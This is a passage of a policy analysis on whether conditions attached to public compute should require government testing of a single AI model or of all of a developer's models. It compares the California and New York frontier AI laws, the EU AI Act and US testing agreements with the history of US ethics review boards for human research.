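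A "new" model is also hard to define, because developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to other software. A company would be filing reports constantly if every small change counted as a new model, but it could transform an old model without reporting anything if only those trained from scratch counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest asking the developer at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. The developer would also report big decisions in between, whatever it called the change.

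A testing condition could work in a similar way. The recipient might send CAISI a list of significant changes every three months, and CAISI would choose what to test. This arrangement would suit a condition that covers the whole developer. Under a model-level condition, someone would still have to decide when a model built with public compute had changed so much that it no longer counted as the same model.

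Some of the dangers in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper do not come from a model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method and use it to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent this. These are good reasons to regulate a company's security and management, but weaker ones to test all its models. Testers could examine every model a developer owned and still learn little about how it vets its staff. The argument supports wider testing mainly where models affect each other, as when a developer uses one to train or monitor another.

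Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise the whole bank, however, because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A chatbot is more like the financial product, because its developer keeps running and changing it. The comparison is less convincing for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer has little control over it after release.

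### A spending trigger and what it misses

The sample law's $1 billion threshold applies to either spending in the previous calendar year or planned spending for the current year, so it would cover a fast-growing company before it had spent the money. The figure is only illustrative, and legislators could count only spending on compute. OpenAI spent several times the threshold on research compute alone in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax would probably fall below it even if salaries were counted.

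Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply to the objection that a developer could divide its spending among several companies rests on four existing legal remedies:

- Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company and hold its owners responsible for what it did.
- Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- Labour law can treat linked businesses as a single employer.
- Banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control.

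A common-control test is easier to use than veil-piercing because it requires no proof of bad motives. Courts generally reserve veil-piercing for serious abuse of the corporate form, and a developer may have ordinary reasons for owning several companies. The sample law doesn't mention affiliates, so it would leave the problem to judges. A compute contract could address the problem in one sentence by counting companies under common control together, much as some duties attached to US chip subsidies extend to a recipient's affiliates.

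Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about a different objection. Models well behind the frontier may eventually be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and a rule for the biggest spenders would miss the companies that make those models. They admit they have no very good answer. If there were only a few such companies, a second set of company-level rules might work. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They have more confidence in protecting critical infrastructure against attack.

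This gap is especially serious for public compute. A startup that further trained a downloaded model on biology might spend only a few million dollars. A $1 billion trigger would not apply to it, no matter how dangerous the resulting model was.

### The case for counting compute

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) sets out the advantages of a compute threshold. Companies and regulators can measure and check the number of operations used in training. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Compute also tracks performance more closely than model size or the amount of training data does, and it is harder to manipulate.

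Bullock and colleagues also acknowledge the main weakness of using compute to judge risk. Compute stands in for ability, which stands in for risk, and the connection can loosen as developers learn to do more with fewer operations. SB 1047's drafters tried two ways of adjusting for changes in technology. The May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, which would have brought in efficient models as methods improved. The final version dropped this and added the $100 million cost test, which would have exempted cheaper models as chip prices fell.

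The final bill would also have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Much less training can add a worrying skill, so a compute contract that covers fine-tuned models would need a far lower threshold, or none.

A public programme can measure compute more easily than a legislature can, because the operator of a public machine has its own records of who used it and for how long. The programme would have to rely on the recipient's disclosures only for training done elsewhere.

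### California: one large model brings in the company

After the veto, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed that September. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The law has further rules for a "large" frontier developer, one that "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person".

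This resembles the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan described, in which a model triggers rules for a company. Some of the duties apply to the company. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

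Each time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must include the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Under the law, a large developer decides what counts as a substantial modification and must explain in its framework how it makes that decision.

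Even the company-wide framework covers only frontier models. If a large developer uses a tenth of the threshold compute to make a small model that is very good at hacking, it doesn't have to publish a risk assessment for that model or report incidents involving it, although the law encourages incident reporting.

The whistleblower rules are broader because they cover danger from any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. They protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report that the developer's activities pose a catastrophic danger. Such an employee could therefore warn the state attorney general about the small hacking model even though no transparency report was due. This is the closest the law comes to covering all of a developer's models, but it depends on an employee coming forward. A specialised biology model might not count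 as a foundation model, because the definition requires broad training data and general outputs.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed independent audits that were to start in 2030, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed a provision that let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, and the legislature must decide whether to adopt them. In the law, legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the legislature may then need to pass another law.

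The definitions only partly cover affiliates. If a rich parent company sets up a subsidiary that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the parent's revenue makes the subsidiary a large frontier developer, so the group can't escape the stricter duties by using a company with no revenue of its own. But the parent's own models stay outside the law unless the parent has also trained a frontier model or initiated the training of one.

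Splitting the training itself might be a better way around the law. One company could pre-train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and its sister company could add 4 × 10²⁵ operations of post-training. The finished model seems to be a frontier model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person has used", and neither company has used enough. A court might reject this reading, since it would defeat the purpose of the law. The same wording has a more sensible effect on a startup that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, which does not become a frontier developer because it used only a little compute.

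### New York's version

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, although she considered its duties too broad and too vague. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

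New York's original RAISE Act applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also set a $5 million threshold for some models with similar capabilities, which could have covered cheap models distilled from expensive ones. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and left out the $5 million threshold. A developer therefore would not need a transparency report for a smaller model distilled from a frontier model, as long as the smaller model's own training stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

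Most of the definitions and duties in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) match California's. But New York defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". This definition would probably cover the two sister companies in the example above, because the state could add their compute together.

New York also requires more of the company itself. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and help pay for the new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the law. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. This would show the state which companies are behind a model and help it enforce any rule about affiliates. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the office can add other reporting requirements.

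The law applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A model trained in Texas can therefore qualify if someone runs it in New York. The wording of Biden's order on federal sites can similarly cover a model because of where it is run.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is more closely tied to individual models. Its strictest rules for developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As Bullock and colleagues explain, a model falls into this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its data, test results and number of users. The Commission could therefore include a small but capable model that California's law would not cover.

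For each such model, the developer must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and evaluate it, including with adversarial tests. These duties don't cover the developer's other models. Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission itself evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, either to check compliance when documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. Neither American state has given its officials a comparable power.

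The Act's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some company-level work. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory adopts one safety and security framework for its models with systemic risk and submits a report on each model. California makes much the same division between a general plan and separate reports.

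### American testing agreements

The American government tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were announced in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, as NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. The agreements also cover testing after release, joint research and work in classified settings.

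Each agreement is between CAISI and a company, but NIST's announcement does not specify which models a developer must submit or what happens if it holds one back. The agreements could cover any model, including one trained entirely on private machines, if the developer is willing. A model-level condition on public compute would cover far fewer models but could require the recipient to submit them.

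President Trump added another route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

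The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The decision depends on classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that gave expert advice on biological weapons but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that developers can do little to challenge a decision and that the order sets no deadline for the government's response.

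This arrangement avoids part of the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan saw in rules based on dangerous abilities. The government measures those abilities, so the company can't escape coverage by neglecting its own tests. But the company still chooses whether to submit a model. It also can't use published criteria to predict whether a model will be covered, as it could with a compute threshold.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not publish it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders can't tell whether the final terms cover anything beyond individual models.

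It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until July. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published a similar view in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

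If they are right, the government can already obtain access to a leading model without offering anything in return. That weakens the case for using public compute as leverage over the largest developers. A compute contract would specify beforehand which models a company must submit, and a court could enforce it. Export controls give the government more power over a release, but a company may not learn what officials want until they intervene.

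Another agreement covers whole companies. In September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These subjects are close to the risks from insiders and poor management that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to regulate. Tests of a model would not reveal those risks.

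The table compares what brings each set of rules into force with what it then covers.

| Rules | Trigger | For each model | For the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training a model with over 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million revenue, including affiliates | Transparency report at release; large developers add risk assessments | Safety framework, summaries of internal risks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
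| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Framework, summaries and incident reports, plus ownership disclosure and fees |
| EU AI Act and code | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | One framework for signatories of the code |
| CAISI agreements | Company signs | Tests before and after release | Joint research |
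| June 2026 order | NSA decides that cyber abilities pass a classified threshold | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | None in the order |

### What a compute condition would add

For a developer such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a condition covering only its most powerful publicly supported model would add little. CAISI probably tests that model already, and California requires the developer to publish a risk assessment. The condition would mainly turn a voluntary arrangement into an obligation, which would matter if relations with the government worsened or new managers lost interest in testing.

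A broader condition could add more, because the current rules cover a large developer's smaller models least. It could cover the small hacking model that falls below California's threshold, or a distilled model that New York's amended law leaves out. But these models also have the weakest connection to the public compute.

A government could spare such a company from repeating work by accepting a recent CAISI evaluation as proof that the company had met the condition. SB 53 similarly lets developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following an approved federal standard. However, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a badly written confidentiality clause in a federal compute agreement could displace a developer's duty under California law to publish its risk assessments.

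Most recipients of public compute get too little of it to reach the thresholds in existing laws, so testing rules for them can't build on those laws. At the rate assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, the largest project in the British open call could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of the American one. The whole machine would need about eight weeks to reach the EU threshold and 17 months to reach the American one. India's Sarvam is an exception, because its subsidised chips could perform roughly 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months. That would pass the EU threshold if all the chips were used on one model, but it is still far below the American threshold.

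A model-level condition would therefore add a new requirement for a startup or university, and might be the only rule requiring it to let outsiders test its model. A drafter who borrowed SB 53's definition of a frontier model to keep the two sets of rules consistent would exempt nearly every recipient of public compute.

New York has gone further and expressly exempted much of this work. Its RAISE Act does not apply to the Empire AI consortium, or to accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. If Empire AI wanted models tested, it would have to require testing in its own terms of use.

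California could write such terms from the start. SB 53 also provides for a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, if the legislature funds the work. The law doesn't make its frontier rules a condition of using the cluster. But in a report due by 1 January 2027, the consortium must recommend how to choose the "users and projects" that CalCompute will support and what rules should govern its use. The consortium could propose testing for each supported project, or for everything a user makes.

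## Ethics review of human research: from funded projects to whole institutions and back

The planners of CalCompute will have to choose between rules for each supported project and rules for everything a user makes. US health officials have faced a similar choice over research on people since 1966. They first required ethics review of the studies they paid for, then tried to extend the requirement to every study at any institution that took their research money, but backed down in 1981. Most universities volunteered for the wider coverage anyway. Many later withdrew, and in March 2026 the government stopped offering the option.

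### Review boards, the Common Rule and assurances

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that examines a study on human subjects before it starts. It has at least five members of varied backgrounds. The board weighs the risks to subjects against the likely benefits and checks that people will give informed consent. It can approve the study, demand changes or reject it. Many universities and hospitals run their own boards, and others use another organisation's board.

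Boards apply the Common Rule, a set of regulations that 15 federal departments and agencies and the CIA adopted in 1991, according to the National Academies' *Regulatory History*. It covers research that those agencies conduct or support, apart from exempt categories, which include many surveys and studies of ordinary teaching methods. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, and these apply no matter who pays for the trial.

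An institution accepts the Common Rule by signing an assurance, a written promise to the government that it will follow the rules. The only kind now in use is the Federalwide Assurance, which must be approved by the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to HHS guidance, a single assurance covers all the institution's federally supported, non-exempt studies and lasts five years. In February 2025 there were 12,533 active assurances, according to *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, OHRP's case for simplifying the paperwork.

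The person who signs the assurance is usually a president or chief executive, and must have legal authority over the institution and every component it lists, such as a university hospital. The assurance doesn't cover a separate company that the signatory cannot represent. Requiring this authority avoids the weakness of compute terms that a researcher accepts with a click. But having a senior official sign doesn't by itself make a rule apply broadly. A university president who signs the assurance promises only that the university's federally supported studies will follow the Common Rule. A compute programme could likewise have a chief executive sign a condition that covers a single model.

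### From grants to institutions

Medical scandals prompted the first federal requirement for ethics review. In 1963 a cancer researcher with a federal grant injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital without explaining the experiment or asking for consent. In February 1966 the US Surgeon General announced that the Public Health Service would fund research on people only if the researcher's colleagues had reviewed the plans.

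*How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag, 2009) describes how this policy spread. By the end of 1966 it explicitly covered the behavioural and social sciences. In 1971 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the Service's parent and the forerunner of HHS, applied the policy to all the research it sponsored. Studies that universities funded themselves still needed no federal review.

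In 1972 the journalist Jean Heller revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service had observed 399 African American men with syphilis for forty years without offering them treatment. The government ran the Tuskegee study and the Brooklyn experiment used federal money, so neither was evidence that privately funded studies needed the same rules. Congress nevertheless wrote the National Research Act of 1974 broadly, requiring any applicant for a Public Health Service grant for research on people to assure the government that it had a board to review research "conducted at or sponsored by such entity".

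The National Research Act of 1974 required universities to have a review board when they applied for federal grants for human research. It didn't mention who paid for the research that the board would review, so it could be read as covering every human study at a university with one federal grant. It could also be read as requiring only that the university have a board, leaving open which unfunded studies the board reviewed. Regulations that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had issued six weeks before the Act covered only research that the department supported.

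HHS (1981) later acknowledged that officials had informally taken the wider view of the Act, but had enforced it only at institutions where the department supported a significant portion of the human research. They only encouraged other institutions to review unfunded work. This trigger had two parts, like the combination of public compute and high spending suggested earlier for AI developers, but it measured an institution's dependence on public money instead of its size. A compute programme that copied this rule would apply the broadest testing duty to the startups and universities that get most of their compute from the state, and the narrowest to the richest developers.

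The department gave inconsistent accounts of its policy. Schrag found that officials argued the Act required review of all research at funded institutions, while the general counsel assured *New York Times* readers that the current policy covered only research the department conducted or supported.

The Act also set up a National Commission to study the problem. The Commission surveyed 61 institutions and found little harm outside medicine, with four of 729 behavioural projects reporting harmful effects. It nevertheless recommended in 1978 that boards review all human research at their institutions. It also urged Congress to pass a law regulating all such research at any institution that received federal money for health care or health research, but Congress never did.

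HEW (1979) proposed that, as a condition of funding, a board would have to review and approve unfunded studies at any institution that received the department's money for non-exempt research on people. Only two sections of the regulations would have applied to the unfunded work, but the proposal would have covered practically every research university, or at least every one with a medical school.

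The department's lawyers had argued for narrower rules while officials were still drafting the proposal. The director of the National Institutes of Health conceded that their version best matched the Act's literal requirements, but he preferred what he called a reasonable interpretation, which included unfunded projects.

### The 1981 decision

The proposal defined research so broadly that it could have required review of interviews with public officials and of students' own projects. Social scientists were furious. One of their leaders was Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Pool had opposed the system since 1975, when the university's review board stopped a colleague from interviewing Boston activists who were breaking the law in a campaign against school busing.

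HHS, as HEW had become in 1980, received more than 500 public comments on the Commission's report and the proposed rules. Just under 100 dealt directly with unfunded research, and most of those opposed the extension. They made several objections:

- The rules suited medical experiments and would be an even greater burden on social scientists if they covered unfunded work.
- Any extension should cover only the kinds of research in which people had suffered abuse.
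- The department had no authority over research it didn't fund.
- Compulsory review before a study could begin was an intrusion on academic freedom, and perhaps a prior restraint that violated the First Amendment.
- Several federal agencies feared that the rules would interfere with their own work at the same institutions.

Some opponents suggested that HHS encourage each institution to design its own protections for unfunded research. The minority in favour of the extension wanted boards to apply the same procedures and criteria whatever the funding source. A few wanted to go further than the proposal and apply every provision of the regulations to unfunded studies.

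Fewer than 100 self-selected comments are weak evidence of what universities as a whole wanted. But HHS also had advice from a new President's Commission on medical ethics, which held hearings in July 1980 and insisted that the regulations should apply only to research the department conducted or supported. The department's general counsel advised that the 1974 Act gave "no clear statutory mandate" for requiring review of research that the Public Health Service did not fund.

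That advice concerned the meaning of one statute, not how far the Constitution lets a funding condition reach. Officials could not rely on the Act's phrase "conducted at or sponsored by such entity" once recipients objected, even though it looked broad. Congress could have avoided the problem by adding "regardless of who pays for it." A legislature that wants a testing condition to cover all of a developer's models should state that it includes models made entirely with private compute.

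Politics may have mattered as much as the law. After Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, Charles McCarthy, the official in charge of the rules, began presenting them as a cut in regulation, which was easier to do because they left out unfunded research. McCarthy later admitted that this description was misleading, according to Schrag. The outgoing health secretary signed the rules on 13 January 1981, in the last week of the Carter administration.

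The final rules contained a compromise. They required review only for non-exempt research that HHS conducted or funded. But an institution that received such funding also had to state the principles it would follow to protect human subjects in all its research, "regardless of source of funding". HHS strongly recommended an IRB or another effective safeguard for studies it did not fund. It added that public money for human research should not go to institutions unwilling to show their commitment to protecting every subject.

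An institution could easily provide the statement of principles by writing its own or adopting an existing code. On a later version of the assurance form, it could choose the Belmont Report, the National Commission's short account of research ethics, or other standards that federal agencies recognised. Neither the regulations nor the form explained what safeguards would satisfy the principles. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) criticised this omission in *Research on Human Subjects* (2006).

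Surprisingly, the vagueness could lead a cautious university to use the IRB it already had, because it didn't know what else would be acceptable. The same might not happen in AI. If a compute programme asked developers for safety principles covering all their models, a developer that already had a thorough testing process might apply it to every model, but one without such a process could publish well-written principles and do nothing more.

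### Why institutions checked the box

HHS encouraged universities to go beyond the compromise. In early 1981, within months of the decision, McCarthy announced that the office would distribute model assurances urging universities to apply federal standards to unfunded research. Edward Pattullo, who had chaired Harvard's IRB and campaigned against the 1979 proposal, estimated that "most" universities had signed them by 1985.

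A US institution could choose to apply the Common Rule to all its non-exempt human research, whoever paid for it. This option became known as "checking the box", after a box on the assurance form. The institution could also add federal protections for pregnant women, fetuses, prisoners and children. More than three quarters of institutions checked the box in the 1990s, according to IRB Advisor's *Experts* (2013), a trade newsletter article.

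An institution that chose to check the box on its Federalwide Assurance gave OHRP authority to investigate studies that HHS had not funded, and had to report serious problems in those studies. Kelly, a compliance analyst at OHRP, writes in *The Implications of "checking the box" on Your Federalwide Assurance* that institutions were often surprised to learn this. Kelly warns that the confusion can lead them to overlook their duty to report incidents promptly.

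The AAUP gave three reasons why most universities used the same review for all their research, and these probably explain much of the box-checking too. A single standard was simpler, since the government had not made clear what else it would accept. A double standard looked bad, because an administrator who proposed lighter rules for unfunded studies would have to argue that IRB review wasn't morally necessary for funded ones either. Administrators also feared that weaker rules would expose the university to lawsuits. The AAUP had the impression that experience didn't justify this fear, but it had no hard evidence.

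Caution seems to have mattered at least as much as principle. According to the National Academies, a survey of 341 IRB chairs soon after the 1981 rules found that almost all the boards had decided not to use the new exemptions for low-risk educational and social research. They reviewed these projects, even government-funded ones, though federal rules no longer required it.

Reviewing all research, rather than only publicly funded studies, gave boards far more work. The AAUP noted that nearly 80% of the projects before the University of Chicago's social science IRB had personal funding, private funding or none. Federal oversight did not grow to match. Between 1990 and 1995, when most institutions had agreed to apply the federal rules to all their research regardless of funding, officials made only 15 site visits in more than 200 investigations, and they chose none of the sites at random.

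Universities did not choose the wider assurance entirely freely, because the office that promoted it also approved the assurances they needed to receive their grants. The AAUP suspected that many professors didn't know there was an alternative. A compute programme could use the same inertia by putting developer-wide testing in its standard agreement and letting recipients strike it out. A startup with nothing alarming to hide might well leave the clause in. But a developer with a worrying private model would have the strongest reason to remove it, so the clause would be least likely to cover the developers the government most needed to test.

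### Unchecking the box

By 2006, 164 institutions had explicitly declined to extend the federal rules to research without federal funding, according to a figure the AAUP obtained through a freedom of information request. They included Harvard, Princeton, Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley.

In 2012 figures from AAHRPP, which accredits research protection programmes, 51% of accredited organisations had unchecked the box. OHRP's figures for research organisations in general were lower. The table uses the numbers in IRB Advisor, and its last column is the remainder.

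| Group | Box unchecked | Common Rule only | Common Rule and some or all extra protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAHRPP-accredited organisations | 51% | 22% | 27% |
| Research organisations, from OHRP | 37% | 32% | 31% |

According to OHRP's figures, 63% of organisations still applied the Common Rule to all their research, a modest decline from "more than three quarters". The decline was largest among accredited organisations, which may have had more staff to design an alternative and whose accrediting body supported the change. In 2011 the University of Southern California started a Flexibility Coalition to share ideas, and more than 50 organisations had joined by 2013.

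Unchecking the box limited the government's authority, but the institutions that described their experience to IRB Advisor kept their own review. The University of Southern California created new exempt categories for unfunded work and approved some low-risk studies for two years. Researchers had to tell the university at once if a study received federal money. Stanford began reviewing about 1,000 non-medical studies every three years instead of annually. Its compliance office audited some of these studies at random, asking for the last three signed consent forms and checking where the money came from.

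Aurora Health Care, a hospital group in Milwaukee, unchecked the box for a still narrower purpose. It created a short application for studies of existing medical records and used the new flexibility only for research that stayed within the organisation. All three institutions aimed to spend less time on low-risk studies, and Southern California and Aurora promised subjects equivalent protection.

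These accounts come from administrators pleased with their own reforms, none of whom measured whether subjects fared better or worse. The AAUP likewise had the impression that many of the 164 institutions continued the same review in practice, but it did not know what procedures they used. The evidence therefore shows that some institutions kept up internal safeguards after limiting federal oversight, but not how many did or how well the safeguards worked.

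The rule about changes in funding would be useful in a compute agreement. A developer might start training a model on its own chips and then win time on a public machine. If the testing condition covers only supported models, the agreement should require the developer to report the change and specify whether testers may examine earlier versions.

### The 2015 proposal and the new form

In September 2015, the Common Rule agencies proposed a more limited extension. It would cover all clinical trials at any US institution that received federal support for non-exempt human research, regardless of who funded the trial, unless the FDA already regulated it. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Common Rule Research Alert* (2015), a law firm's briefing, gave an example of a trial that would be newly covered, a surgical trial with no federal support and no FDA-regulated products.

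This plan would have met one of the main complaints of 1981 by leaving unfunded interviews and surveys alone. Any federal support for human research would still have triggered it, but it covered only clinical trials, which can injure people. The agencies dropped the plan, announcing in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) that they would not expand the policy to clinical trials without federal funding. They did so because of negative public comments, according to the Life Sciences Law & Industry Report (2017).

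It is unclear how many people opposed this particular change. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) reported that the government received more than 2,100 comments on the whole package, and that over 95% of commenters objected to at least one proposal. But the package ran to more than 500 pages and included a much-disputed plan to require consent for research on blood and tissue samples that carried no names. The 95% figure therefore can't show that universities rejected wider coverage of clinical trials.

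The 2017 rule narrowed the system instead. It dropped the requirement for a statement of principles, and OHRP announced that it would remove the box from the assurance form. The form didn't change for another nine years. OHRP said it had delayed partly to give institutions time to work with their state legislatures, since unchecking the box could affect which state rules applied to them. One member of the public said this would happen in Virginia.

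HHS's *Agency Information Collection Request* (2025) set out the changes for public comment, and the new form came into use in March 2026. According to OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026), the changes were meant to reduce unnecessary burden and clarify which research the HHS regulations cover. The new form saves little time, since OHRP estimated that it would take 20 minutes to complete instead of 30. The change in federal authority is more important. The assurance in OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029* applies only to research that a Common Rule agency conducts or supports. The form has no box to check for other studies and doesn't ask for principles covering them.

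A university can still apply the Common Rule to all its human research as its own policy, but OHRP will not oversee the studies that lack federal support. The voluntary arrangement depended on both the university and the government, and the government withdrew. The same could happen to a developer that volunteered all its models for testing. If CAISI later decided to concentrate on publicly supported models, the developer could continue its internal tests but would lose the outside check on the rest.

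### Academic freedom and the rights of subjects

The strongest criticism of institution-wide review came from scholars who thought IRBs already had too much power. A board decides whether a study's risks are reasonable in relation to the importance of the knowledge it may produce, so researchers' colleagues can block work they don't think is valuable enough. The AAUP saw this as an obvious threat to academic freedom, made worse because the regulations provided no right of appeal.

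The AAUP's report described a board that told a linguist to have members of a preliterate tribe read and sign consent forms. It also described a study of substance abuse treatment at several sites, where researchers spent nearly 18 months and 17% of their budget getting approval from nine boards. The researchers believed that none of the changes the boards demanded had made the subjects safer. The AAUP recommended that universities create separate procedures for research without federal funding, and suggested that approval from a student's own department might be enough for some projects.

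The AAUP selected these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how often review goes wrong. Survey results are milder. In the National Commission's study, 54% of social and behavioural researchers and 43% of biomedical researchers agreed that the system had impeded research at their institution at least to some extent, but almost all researchers thought it had helped to protect subjects. A later survey of political science departments and IRB chairs found that boards approved 88% of political science proposals without changes.

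Supporters of wider review reply that a person's rights don't depend on who pays for the experiment. An untested drug is equally dangerous whether a federal agency or a private donor funds the trial. The AAUP agreed, writing that subjects' rights could hardly "wax and wane in moral importance" with the source of funding, but it didn't conclude that all research needs the same review. Someone answering a questionnaire and someone having surgery can have an equal right to protection without needing the same committee to protect them.

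McCarthy gave another reason to treat funded work differently. In 1980, while opposing an exemption for all interview research, McCarthy distinguished risks that people take on their own initiative from risks they take at the request of researchers using the department's money. On this view, a government has a special responsibility for harm from research it funds, in addition to its general duty to protect the public. That supports a strict rule for funded studies, and suggests that the government should protect everyone else through general law, as it does with the FDA's rules for drug trials.

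Both arguments apply to AI. The danger from a private model is a good reason to test it, but it doesn't settle whether a compute agreement is the right way to require the test. The academic-freedom objection is weaker against a condition that only gives testers access, because they could not forbid a model the way an IRB can forbid a study. University researchers might still object if they had to prepare their own models for testers because a colleague had received compute.

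### From universities to AI developers

The versions of the ethics rules suggest several ways to write a testing condition between the narrowest and the widest.

| Version | Research without federal support | Equivalent for public compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 proposal | A board must approve it | Testers may examine all the developer's models |
| 1981 statement of principles | The institution states how it will protect subjects | The developer adopts safety principles for all its models, but must submit only supported ones |
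| Checked box | The institution volunteers for federal oversight | The developer volunteers its other models for testing |
| 2015 proposal | Clinical trials must follow the Common Rule | Testers may also examine private models of a risky type, such as those for biology |
| 2026 form | No duty under the assurance | Testers may examine supported models only |

A university with federal grants already had access to an IRB, so it could send unfunded studies to the same committee with the same forms. A developer has no equivalent if the testing body is outside the company. Each extra model means new access arrangements, more engineering work and another set of secrets to protect. Developers are therefore less likely than universities to extend the testing duty to all their models for the sake of simplicity.

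Universities also found it hard to give up federal research money, whereas a leading AI company can decline public compute. A small startup is closer to a university in this respect, but it has fewer administrators to run a voluntary programme and may have less of a reputation to protect.

Some differences between AI and human research favour wider coverage in AI. A clinical trial and a sociologist's interviews at the same university usually have little effect on each other, so a board can judge them separately. An AI developer's models are more closely connected, so a rule limited to supported projects would miss more at a developer than at a university. A dangerous model can also harm people who never agreed to any risk, whereas a badly designed study mostly endangers its participants.

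Health officials could also suspend research across a whole institution. In May 1999 they halted all research at Duke University Medical Center for five days. In July 2001 they suspended nearly all research at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy young woman died in an asthma study, according to the National Academies. A compute programme could similarly require testing only for supported models but withdraw all of a developer's public compute if the developer concealed one of them. That threat would deter a startup that relied on public compute more than a company with its own data centres, which would lose much less.

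## Biosafety rules that cover a whole institution

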